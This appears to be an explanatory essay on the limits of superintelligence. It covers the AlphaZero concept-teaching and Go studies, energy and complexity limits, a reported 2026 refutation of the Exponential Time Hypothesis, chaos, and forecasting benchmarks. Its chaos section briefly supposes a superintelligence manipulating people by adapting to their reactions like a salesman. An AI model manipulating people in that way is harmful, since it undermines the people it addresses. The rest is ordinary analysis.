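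A superintelligence might find a proof so long that one person could read only half of one per cent of it in a fifty-year working life. A computer could check the proof, and anyone could then use the theorem, but understanding the proof would be harder. Ten thousand people could divide it up and read it all in a year, but each would know only a fragment. Mathematicians have already done something like this with the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a kind of algebra. That proof runs to more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors.

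Specialists understand the outline of that proof because it has a structure they can summarise. The superintelligence's proof might have one too. If each claim rested on ten more detailed ones, the ninth level down would have a billion lines. A person could read the top few levels, pick any line at the bottom and trace how it supports the main result, perhaps in a day. That person could fairly be said to understand the proof without having read most of it.

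But the proof might have no such structure. It might consist of a billion separate cases, each needing its own calculation. Then the superintelligence could go through the cases faster than we could, but it would not understand the proof more deeply, because there would be nothing deeper to understand.

The more worrying possibility is that the proof is only forty pages long in the superintelligence's own concepts, but each concept would take a person centuries to learn. Deutsch could say that this is still a difference in degree, because someone who lived long enough would learn them all. McGinn could say that people might be unable to learn some of the concepts however long they lived. Either way, people who live about eighty years could check the proof and use the theorem but would never understand why it was true.

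### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Games offer some evidence about how much of a superhuman program's knowledge people can absorb. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

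They treated a concept as a list of weights, v, that gives a score to the network's internal activity, z, in any position. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare a continuation it preferred (z⁺) with one it rejected (z⁻). They then looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

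This produced many candidate concepts, and the researchers used two filters to remove most of them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version improved on new positions of the same type. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

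The grandmasters were among the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players. Each saw puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept, and chose a move in each. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
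|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two after studying it.

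The lessons failed to teach other concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one about playing for space while behind on material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster rejected the right pawn move because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless.

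Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises, ties and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32 when calculated in the usual way. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves in these puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this, but think players this experienced look for such moves anyway. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may also understate what they learned.

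The 2023 version concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Many of the concepts removed by the first filter were probably noise, or things the weaker program already knew, but any concept that was too hard to pass on would have been removed too. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but not that they can learn all of them.

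### Go after AlphaGo

A much larger study looked at what professionals learned without a special course. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, the superhuman Go program, estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own best move, and the quality of the move was:

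quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

The quality of human players' moves in Go barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. Based on estimates from the Go program KataGo, the average improvement was worth about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, they are worth about 18 percentage points by move 60.

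The researchers also looked at the first move in each game that made it different from every earlier game in their records. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points worse. Players also began making novel moves earlier in the game.

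Shin and colleagues found several signs that memorising the programs' moves did not fully explain the professionals' improvement. Move quality rose by a similar amount among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had diverged from every earlier game by move 21, and it rose when a player's opponent had just departed from KataGo's best line. So professionals seem to have learned some general ideas that they could apply in new positions.

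The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, because every professional had access to them at about the same time, but the timing makes any other cause unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the study measured the improvement with KataGo, and players who had studied with similar programs may have picked up those programs' stylistic preferences as well as their strengths.

In these two games, the gap between people and the programs differs from the gap between chimpanzees and us, because people can learn from the programs. Grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero in a few sessions. But neither study suggests that people came close to the programs' level. Much of a program's strength comes from examining huge numbers of positions, which people cannot be taught to do.

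Games also make it unusually easy for people to learn from a program. The whole board is visible, and the program can explain a move by showing the moves that would follow, in a notation people already use. Most of the chess concepts combined familiar ones, such as weak pawns and sacrifices, in unfamiliar ways. A superintelligence's ideas in physics or mathematics might need concepts with no human counterpart, which might take years to teach if people could learn them at all. A chess player can also test a strange move in a few minutes by playing it out, while a biologist might wait ten years for an experiment to show whether an equally strange theory was worth learning.

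## Physical, mathematical and evolutionary limits on intelligence

Chess and Go programs are far better than any human player, but board games are weak evidence about how far a mind could surpass humans in science, politics or business. Other arguments about how much room there is above human intelligence don't depend on any particular task. People who expect a lot of room mostly point to the accidents that shaped the human brain and to changes engineers can make to a machine but not to a brain, while people who expect little point to physical and mathematical limits that apply to every mind.

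### The first brain that was good enough

People have farmed for about 12,000 years, or about 500 generations, which is probably too little time for natural selection to have changed the brain greatly. So people built cities, laboratories and computers with much the same brains their ancestors used for hunting and gathering. If an earlier, less able species could have built these things, it would probably have done so first. Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation than to the most intelligent species possible.

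The timing is less close than this suggests. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, and farming began independently in several regions soon after the last ice age ended, so a warmer climate may have mattered more than any change in the brain. But 300,000 years is still short by the standards of evolution, so a weaker form of the argument still holds.

Human brains also face constraints unrelated to the benefits of greater intelligence. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists several. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and the brain's energy use limits the number of cells. Neurons send signals slowly and somewhat unreliably, and as their number grows, wiring takes up more of the brain's volume. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the benefits of intelligence would run out at exactly the level these constraints impose.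 He also mentions the alternative that each gain in intelligence has always brought less benefit than the one before, but enough for natural selection to keep favouring it.

Even if evolution did not optimise the human brain for intelligence, the brain could still be close to the best possible. People did not evolve to play noughts and crosses, for example, yet an attentive adult plays it perfectly. Showing that the brain is far from optimal also requires showing that performance still rises steeply with ability at the human level.

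The opposite inference fails too. Natural selection has worked on bird flight for about 150 million years, but an airliner is faster than any bird and carries hundreds of people. Engineers could use aluminium and kerosene, and an airliner doesn't have to grow from an egg. (It also can't land on a branch or live on worms, so the comparison depends on which tasks and resources count.)

A study cited by Sotala suggests that extra ability keeps improving performance up to the top of the human range, though it can't show what happens beyond it. The study followed more than 5,000 talented young people for decades, all in roughly the top 1 per cent of ability. Of the top quarter of this group, 3 per cent later got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4 per cent of the bottom quarter. For patents, the figures were 7.5 and 3.8 per cent, rising to 19 per cent for a group selected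 at the level of one person in 10,000. Universities give tenure to whoever looks best, so a tiny advantage in ability could decide who gets the job without much affecting the work. The patent figures are less open to this objection.

Sotala also reports an argument of Yudkowsky's from brain size. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the gap in ability is enormous. If every step up in ability required multiplying brain size, a fourfold increase should have made very little difference. However, some of the gap comes from culture, so the extra brain tissue can't explain all of it.

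### What engineers can change in a machine

According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have advantages that grow as computers improve. Engineers can speed up a machine's input, output and internal processing, enlarge its working memory, move it to better hardware, copy it and pool what the copies learn, none of which is possible with a brain.

A fast nerve signal covers about 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, while light covers 300 kilometres. A machine could therefore be as wide as a small country and have no longer delays between its parts than a brain does. But size trades off against speed of thought. Light needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway around the Earth, which would feel like 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A mind that fast would have to be compact, or consist of parts that work largely independently between messages.

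Because of these advantages, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of machines. They add that more computing doesn't automatically bring more intelligence, because brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic field, including chess, and most breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly.

Genewein and colleagues also report an argument that people's slowness at taking in and giving out information might be useful. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that it forces them to form compact abstractions in order to plan and communicate. A machine with very fast connections might never need such abstractions and so might never learn them. Training on human writing seems to give models at least some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

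### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees, the minimum energy per erasure is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum.

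The brain performs far fewer operations than that. Roughly 10¹⁵ signals cross the connections between its neurons each second, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. At that rate, each signal uses about as much energy as erasing seven million bits at the Landauer limit. This gap does not by itself show that a 20-watt machine could be millions of times more intelligent than a person.

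But the number of bits erased doesn't measure intelligence. One signal between neurons may do work that would take a digital computer many erasures, and nobody knows how many erasures a good idea requires. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. The comparison therefore shows that energy doesn't prevent computing far more efficient than a brain's, but it doesn't show how much intelligence the extra computing would produce.

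Efficiency may also matter less than it seems, because a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws a billion watts uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's AI chips use more energy per operation than the brain on this rough count, and Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which is closer to what brains do, could in principle be more efficient than digital.

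### Problems that double in size

The mathematical case that there is little room above human intelligence starts from problems in which each added element doubles the number of possibilities. Suppose a row of on/off switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules, and the only method is to try every combination. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second needs up to 37 years for 60 switches and about 38 million years for 80. A computer a million times faster could handle 80 switches in 38 years, so the extra speed adds only 20 switches, because a million is roughly 2²⁰.

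If the important problems in science and planning were like this, even an enormous advantage in speed would make little difference. But a better method can help far more than a faster computer. When every rule involves three switches, the problem is called 3-SAT, and computer scientists have long had methods whose running time grows by a factor of about 1.31 for each added switch instead of 2. At a billion steps a second, such a method would take a few seconds for 80 switches (ignoring the extra work in each step), while exhaustive search would take 38 million years. This hardness argument therefore counts mainly against speed superintelligence, and much less against a mind that finds better methods.

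These running times are also for the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst case requires. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, but in 2006 mathematicians found the optimal route for a case with 85,900 stops. For most purposes, a route 1 per cent longer than the best would do just as well. Computational hardness therefore limits machines less than the worst cases suggest, but good approximations can also leave little room for improvement. A delivery firm whose routes are already within 1 per cent of the optimum would gain almost nothing from a more intelligent route planner.

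Code-makers are an exception, because they choose problems whose typical cases are hard, but someone who can't break a code may still be able to steal the key.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

Most claims that a problem is hard for every possible method are unproven assumptions. The best-known concerns the classes P and NP. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) describes P as the problems that a computer can easily solve, and NP as those whose solutions are easy to check, like a completed Sudoku. Nearly all experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it, and there is a $1 million prize for a proof either way. Some problems in NP have later been shown to be in P as well. Computer scientists had known since the 1970s that testing whether a number is prime was in NP, and in 2002 three researchers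 in Kanpur showed that it was also in P.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 1999. The hypothesis is that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of switches and c is a fixed number greater than 1. If it is true, better methods could slow this growth, but it would still be exponential.

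On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential and which can also count all the solutions. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof hours later, and that both companies' models had reached their proofs on 16 October.

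Both companies say they checked their proofs in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker result than the written paper, though that result would still refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review, and Enter.co quotes their warning that their involvement should not count as certification. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* also described the proofs as not yet independently verified. Since a machine has checked the steps, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement contradicts the hypothesis. The proofs are probably right, but for now they are best treated as candidate refutations.

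If the result is right, the rule that a million-fold speed-up adds only a few dozen switches no longer holds for very large cases of 3-SAT. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the time grew as 2^√n, where n is the number of switches. A computer that could manage 100 switches would then manage 900 after a million-fold speed-up, because √n could rise by 20, from 10 to 30. GeekWeek reports that the new method needs so much hardware that its practical effect is very limited for now, and Enter.co stresses that it is still too slow to put 3-SAT in P.

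Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to conclude that other problems could not be solved quickly, and according to NDTV, one researcher thought about 50 of his own might be affected. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised. The belief that no fast method exists rests largely on clever people having failed to find one, so it is a poor guide to what a better mind might find.

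Some hardness results are theorems, though, so no discovery will overturn them. For example, mathematicians have proved that working out who wins from a given position, in chess generalised to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue for a different kind of ceiling. They imagine a mind with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, and ask what it still could not predict. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

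1. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle could calculate the whole future.
2. This requires exact knowledge. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present gives an approximate forecast only for a short time.
3. Some error always remains. Instruments have finite precision, theories and calculations are approximate, nothing is completely isolated from outside forces, and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.
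4. So nobody can reliably predict the detailed behaviour of a chaotic system far ahead, however intelligent they are.

Measuring more accurately helps, but very slowly. If errors double every d seconds, the initial error is e and the forecast is useful until the error reaches E, it lasts for:

t = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

Suppose errors double every second and a forecaster can tolerate an error of one metre. Measuring to the nearest millimetre gives a useful forecast for about ten seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more seconds, for a total of about twenty. Measuring to the width of an atom would extend the forecast to about 33 seconds. A forecast for a full minute would require measuring to less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

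As with the switches, when a difficulty grows exponentially, multiplying the available resources adds only a fixed amount to what can be done.

Heninger and Johnson accept that chaotic systems are partly predictable. A forecaster can predict that July will be warmer than January, though not what the weather will be on a particular day next year. In simple cases, a forecaster can work out how often each outcome occurs, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In harder cases, even those frequencies change unpredictably.

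They also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though it is unclear whether this affects the whole brain. If it does, a superintelligence might be unable to foresee how someone would respond to an argument or a threat, which would make people harder to manipulate. Chaos could also make it much harder to copy a brain into software, because a simplified model of each neuron might not be accurate enough. But the copy would only have to think roughly as well as the original person, not predict what that person would do next. Engineers can also build AI without copying a brain.

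The mathematics is sound, and it does show that some tasks have a ceiling no intelligence can raise. It doesn't show that people are near that ceiling, which depends on how much of the predictable part they already predict. (For the weather, Heninger and Johnson say that simulations become useless after about ten days.)

### Steering instead of predicting

Someone who can't predict a system may still be able to control it. In the example where errors double every second, an engineer who measures the position to the nearest millimetre and corrects it once a second lets the error grow to only about two millimetres between corrections. The engineer can keep doing this for a year without ever having a forecast that is good for more than ten seconds. Similarly, most people can ride a bicycle along a rough road, though nobody can predict the path it would take without a rider.

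Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to steer a system, since a small push now has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used the chaotic motion of a spacecraft near the Earth and Moon to send it to a comet with very little fuel.

An agent can also avoid depending on a prediction at all. A casino makes money even though it can't predict any spin of the roulette wheel, and a family that can't predict floods can live on a hill. Likewise, a system trying to persuade someone would not need to predict the whole conversation, because it could adapt to the person's reaction to each remark, as a good salesman does.

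This reply weakens the argument from chaos a good deal, but steering requires frequent observation and enough power to act in time. Nobody has the machinery to push a hurricane off course, and a better mind without that machinery couldn't do it either. Steering is also harder when opponents are steering too. Chaos therefore limits distant observers and planners who must commit years ahead much more than it limits an agent that can keep adjusting.

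### What human experts can and can't learn

Sotala's 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence, who argues that errors accumulate in any forecast until more computing no longer helps. Since good decisions depend on forecasts, Lawrence infers that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

Sotala tests this against research on human experts. Experience makes people good at some jobs, such as forecasting the weather or judging livestock, but apparently not at others, such as picking shares or deciding who should get parole. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if there are stable links between what they can observe and what happens next, and they get quick, clear feedback. Where there are no such links, neither talent nor practice helps, which supports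 Lawrence's argument.

Whether a field seems predictable depends partly on who is studying it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere. Poker and war are highly uncertain, but skill still improves the chances of winning. People also seem to work with very small models of the world. Klein found that when they imagine how a situation will develop, they use about three causes and six steps. Sotala cites Klein's example of a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The professor's main mistake was believing that the government would close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. Less skilled experts could name only two of the three factors and mostly fell back on ideology.

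A machine could keep track of thousands of factors and correct its model after every error. Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. In the 2016 draft, Sotala went further and claimed that these limits hardly form a meaningful upper bound in practice. The later version's abstract omits this claim, and the milder conclusion is better supported. The professor did better than his rivals by adding one factor, but this is no evidence that adding a thousand would help a thousand times as much. With few past cases to learn from, a model with thousands of factors can easily mistake coincidences for causes. The lack of feedback that limits parole officers would also limit a machine, unless it could find better records.

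### DeepMind's table of limits

Genewein and colleagues collect the fundamental limits on a superintelligence in a table, which in shortened form reads:

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy cost of erasing information |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or societies that nobody can simulate precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | Impossible arrangements of matter, and the time, energy and materials that building takes |
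| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge, imprecise measurements, imperfect control |
| Complexity theory | Problems that may be too hard to solve in practice, as in P versus NP |
| Logic | Gödel's proof that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given system of rules |

They admit that these limits don't easily show whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

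Finding out how much medicine could improve requires studying medicine, because the general limits on intelligence don't settle the question. In the case of ageing, Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs and has no obvious connection to cells. The Landauer limit would matter only if finding a cure took an astronomical amount of computing, and nobody knows whether it does. Part of the problem may be as hard as the worst cases of 3-SAT, but doctors need only a treatment that works, not the best possible one. Time is the limit that clearly applies, since a trial might have to follow patients for decades. That could delay a proven cure, but it can't rule one out.

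### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more a field would achieve with more intelligence. The answer depends on experiments, data, physical laws and human institutions, much as, in economics, the extra output from one more farm worker depends on how much land the farm has.

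Suppose a drug project takes ten years: four of thinking, five for ten half-year experiments in a row, and one for approval. A machine that thought instantly, but no better than people, would shorten it to six years. If the machine also thought better, it might need only three experiments, and the project would take two and a half years. Better thinking can replace some of the data, but never all of it. AIXI, the theoretical maximum of the Legg–Hutter score, is one way to define the least data any system could need. Approval would still take a year even if the machine knew the right drug from the start, unless the regulator changed its rules.

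Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to be a severe constraint at first, but he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, so he doesn't conclude that there is little headroom. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He runs a company that sells AI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but a tenfold gain is much smaller than the factors of a million that appear in arguments about hardware.

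The same approach predicts different gains in different fields. Mathematics needs no experiments and little data, so more intelligence should keep producing more results as long as there are theorems worth proving. In particle physics, a machine might learn all it can from existing measurements and then have to wait for a larger accelerator.

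## How far above humans performance can go, task by task

For a few tasks, people have measured how well the best humans and the best machines do, and sometimes they also know the best possible result. The gap varies widely between tasks.

### Chess and Go

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. The strongest chess programs, such as Stockfish, are rated at about 3,600 or higher on separate lists for programs. Taken literally, this gap means that Carlsen at his peak would draw about three games in a hundred against the best program and lose the rest. This estimate is rough because programs' ratings now come almost entirely from games against other programs.

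Nobody knows what perfect play is for the whole game of chess, but programmers have worked it out for positions with few pieces. They start from every possible checkmate and work backwards, one move at a time, until every position has a proven result. By 2012 they had done this for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In one of these, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force mate.

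Even simple chess endings are hard for people. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves, while a computer defended perfectly. The position he was given takes 31 moves with perfect play. He failed, studied the ending for a couple of weeks, then tried again and won the rook on the fiftieth move.

Most experts expect that a chess game between perfect players would be a draw. Top programs draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from lopsided openings. Suppose a perfect player won two games in a hundred against today's best program and drew the other 98. It would score 51 per cent, a lead of only 7 rating points. From the normal starting position, there may therefore be a lot of room above human performance but very little above the best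 programs. The draws don't prove this, though, because similar programs can share a weakness that neither exploits.

Go has shown less sign of a ceiling. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100 against an earlier version that had won 60 games in a row against top professionals. The next year Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat the leading professional Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start. Some professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player, but nobody can check this, since researchers have solved Go only on very small boards. Superhuman Go programs also still make huge mistakes. One of them, KataGo, has lost to a program that amateurs can beat.

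### Weather

Meteorologists have long thought that detailed forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks, however good the forecaster. The figure dates from 1966, when researchers found that errors in an early simulation of the atmosphere doubled every five days. A 2019 study with much better simulations found a similar limit, which co-author Kerry Emanuel, an MIT meteorologist quoted by Penn State, put at "around two weeks".

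According to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), cutting the error in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend midlatitude weather forecasts by at most five days, even with a nearly perfect model. A tenfold change equals about 3.3 doublings, so this implies that errors double roughly every day and a half.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. They started with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at a past moment and had GraphCast forecast the following days. They compared the forecast with what had happened, calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

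Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. On average, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and in the worst case by 77 per cent. For 61 of these times, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. These forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average. They still had detectable skill at 33 days.

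But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. The same problem arises with coin tosses. Suppose you start with a number between 0 and 1, double it repeatedly, and drop the whole-number part each time. Before each doubling, you write "heads" if the number is at least a half and "tails" if not. Each binary digit of the starting number determines one result, so someone who already knows the results of thirty coin tosses can always find a starting number that reproduces them, but they couldn't have known which number to choose before the tosses.

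GraphCast has much less freedom than this. The starting conditions contain only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather they had to reproduce, so the good fit does show that the model can follow the real atmosphere closely for a long time. The adjustments were also about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so these starting conditions are plausible, but a forecaster can't pick them out from all the others. When Vonich and Hakim applied the average adjustment to every forecast, it reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent over 30 days.

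Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error on the fourth day fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. This improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so a good fit doesn't show that the fault lay in the starting conditions. When they accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these helped both models, the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, which suggests that some of the corrections are real.

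GraphCast may also not be sensitive enough to small errors. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances are thought to grow very fast and spread to larger scales, which is the main reason for expecting a two-week limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack this effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward a day or an hour at a time. The daily version was skilful for 9.3 days, and its small errors grew slowly. The hourly version was skilful for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew more like those in physical simulations.

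Vonich and Hakim suggest that small disturbances may barely affect large weather patterns, in which case ignoring them is not a flaw in the AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also think theories of predictability need revisiting. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, but nobody has beaten it with a real forecast of daily weather. Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecast?* that outside experts were cautious about the 30-day result.

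AI models now outperform the best physical simulations on many measures when forecasting the weather up to about two weeks ahead. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that they often became unstable. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, had more success with a model that predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. On several measures, it beats the leading European physical forecasts five to six weeks ahead.

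Weather forecasting also shows that a claimed limit on a task may apply only to one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, whereas neural networks learn how weather patterns develop and can apply this to days unlike any in the records.

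### Elections, wars and other human affairs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that trained humans already perform close to the limit in some important tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

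Their argument about forecasting rests on the idea that much of the error can't be removed. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows how this works. If a forecaster gives an event a probability q, the score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event's true chance is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

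The forecaster can reduce only the second term. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. Someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects a score of 0.25, someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and a perfect forecaster expects 0.21. The person who says 0.6 has already achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement.

Better information can change p. Suppose reliable private polls show that two-thirds of these events have a 95 per cent chance of happening and the rest a 20 per cent chance. The average is still 70 per cent, but a forecaster with the polls expects a score of about 0.085, far better than 0.21, the best possible without them.

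Better reasoning might have the same effect. The true chance in this formula must mean the best estimate anyone could make from the available evidence, and nobody knows what that is for an election. If experts agree on 0.7, they may have reached the limit, or they may all have missed the same clue in public data. The formula implies that forecasters near the limit have little room to improve, but nobody can tell from it whether forecasters are that close.

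One way to find out is to see whether machines do better. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own test. AI systems matched the superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from data such as share prices and conflict records. Later, an AI system scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which the institute considers a better test of human-like skill.

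Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main objection is fair. The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the institute has to estimate how they would compare on the same questions. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

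Direct contests avoid this problem. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament with 297 scored questions for 173 AI systems, most of them entered by outsiders, and compared the best systems with professional forecasters. The professionals won, but the gap had almost closed. The leading AI systems' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so their order was largely due to luck.

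The Metaculus Cup is a smaller contest in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an edition in which humans came first and second and an AI system third. An AI system won a later Cup in 2026.

Fifty questions are too few to establish which forecaster is better. Suppose every event has a true chance of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. Over fifty questions, the worse forecaster will finish ahead about 22 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 5 per cent would take about 230 questions. With hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilful.

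Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best people but have not clearly moved ahead. We would expect this if both were close to a limit, but also if AI systems were passing the human level on their way to much better performance. If AI scores stop improving over the next few years, that will favour the first explanation.

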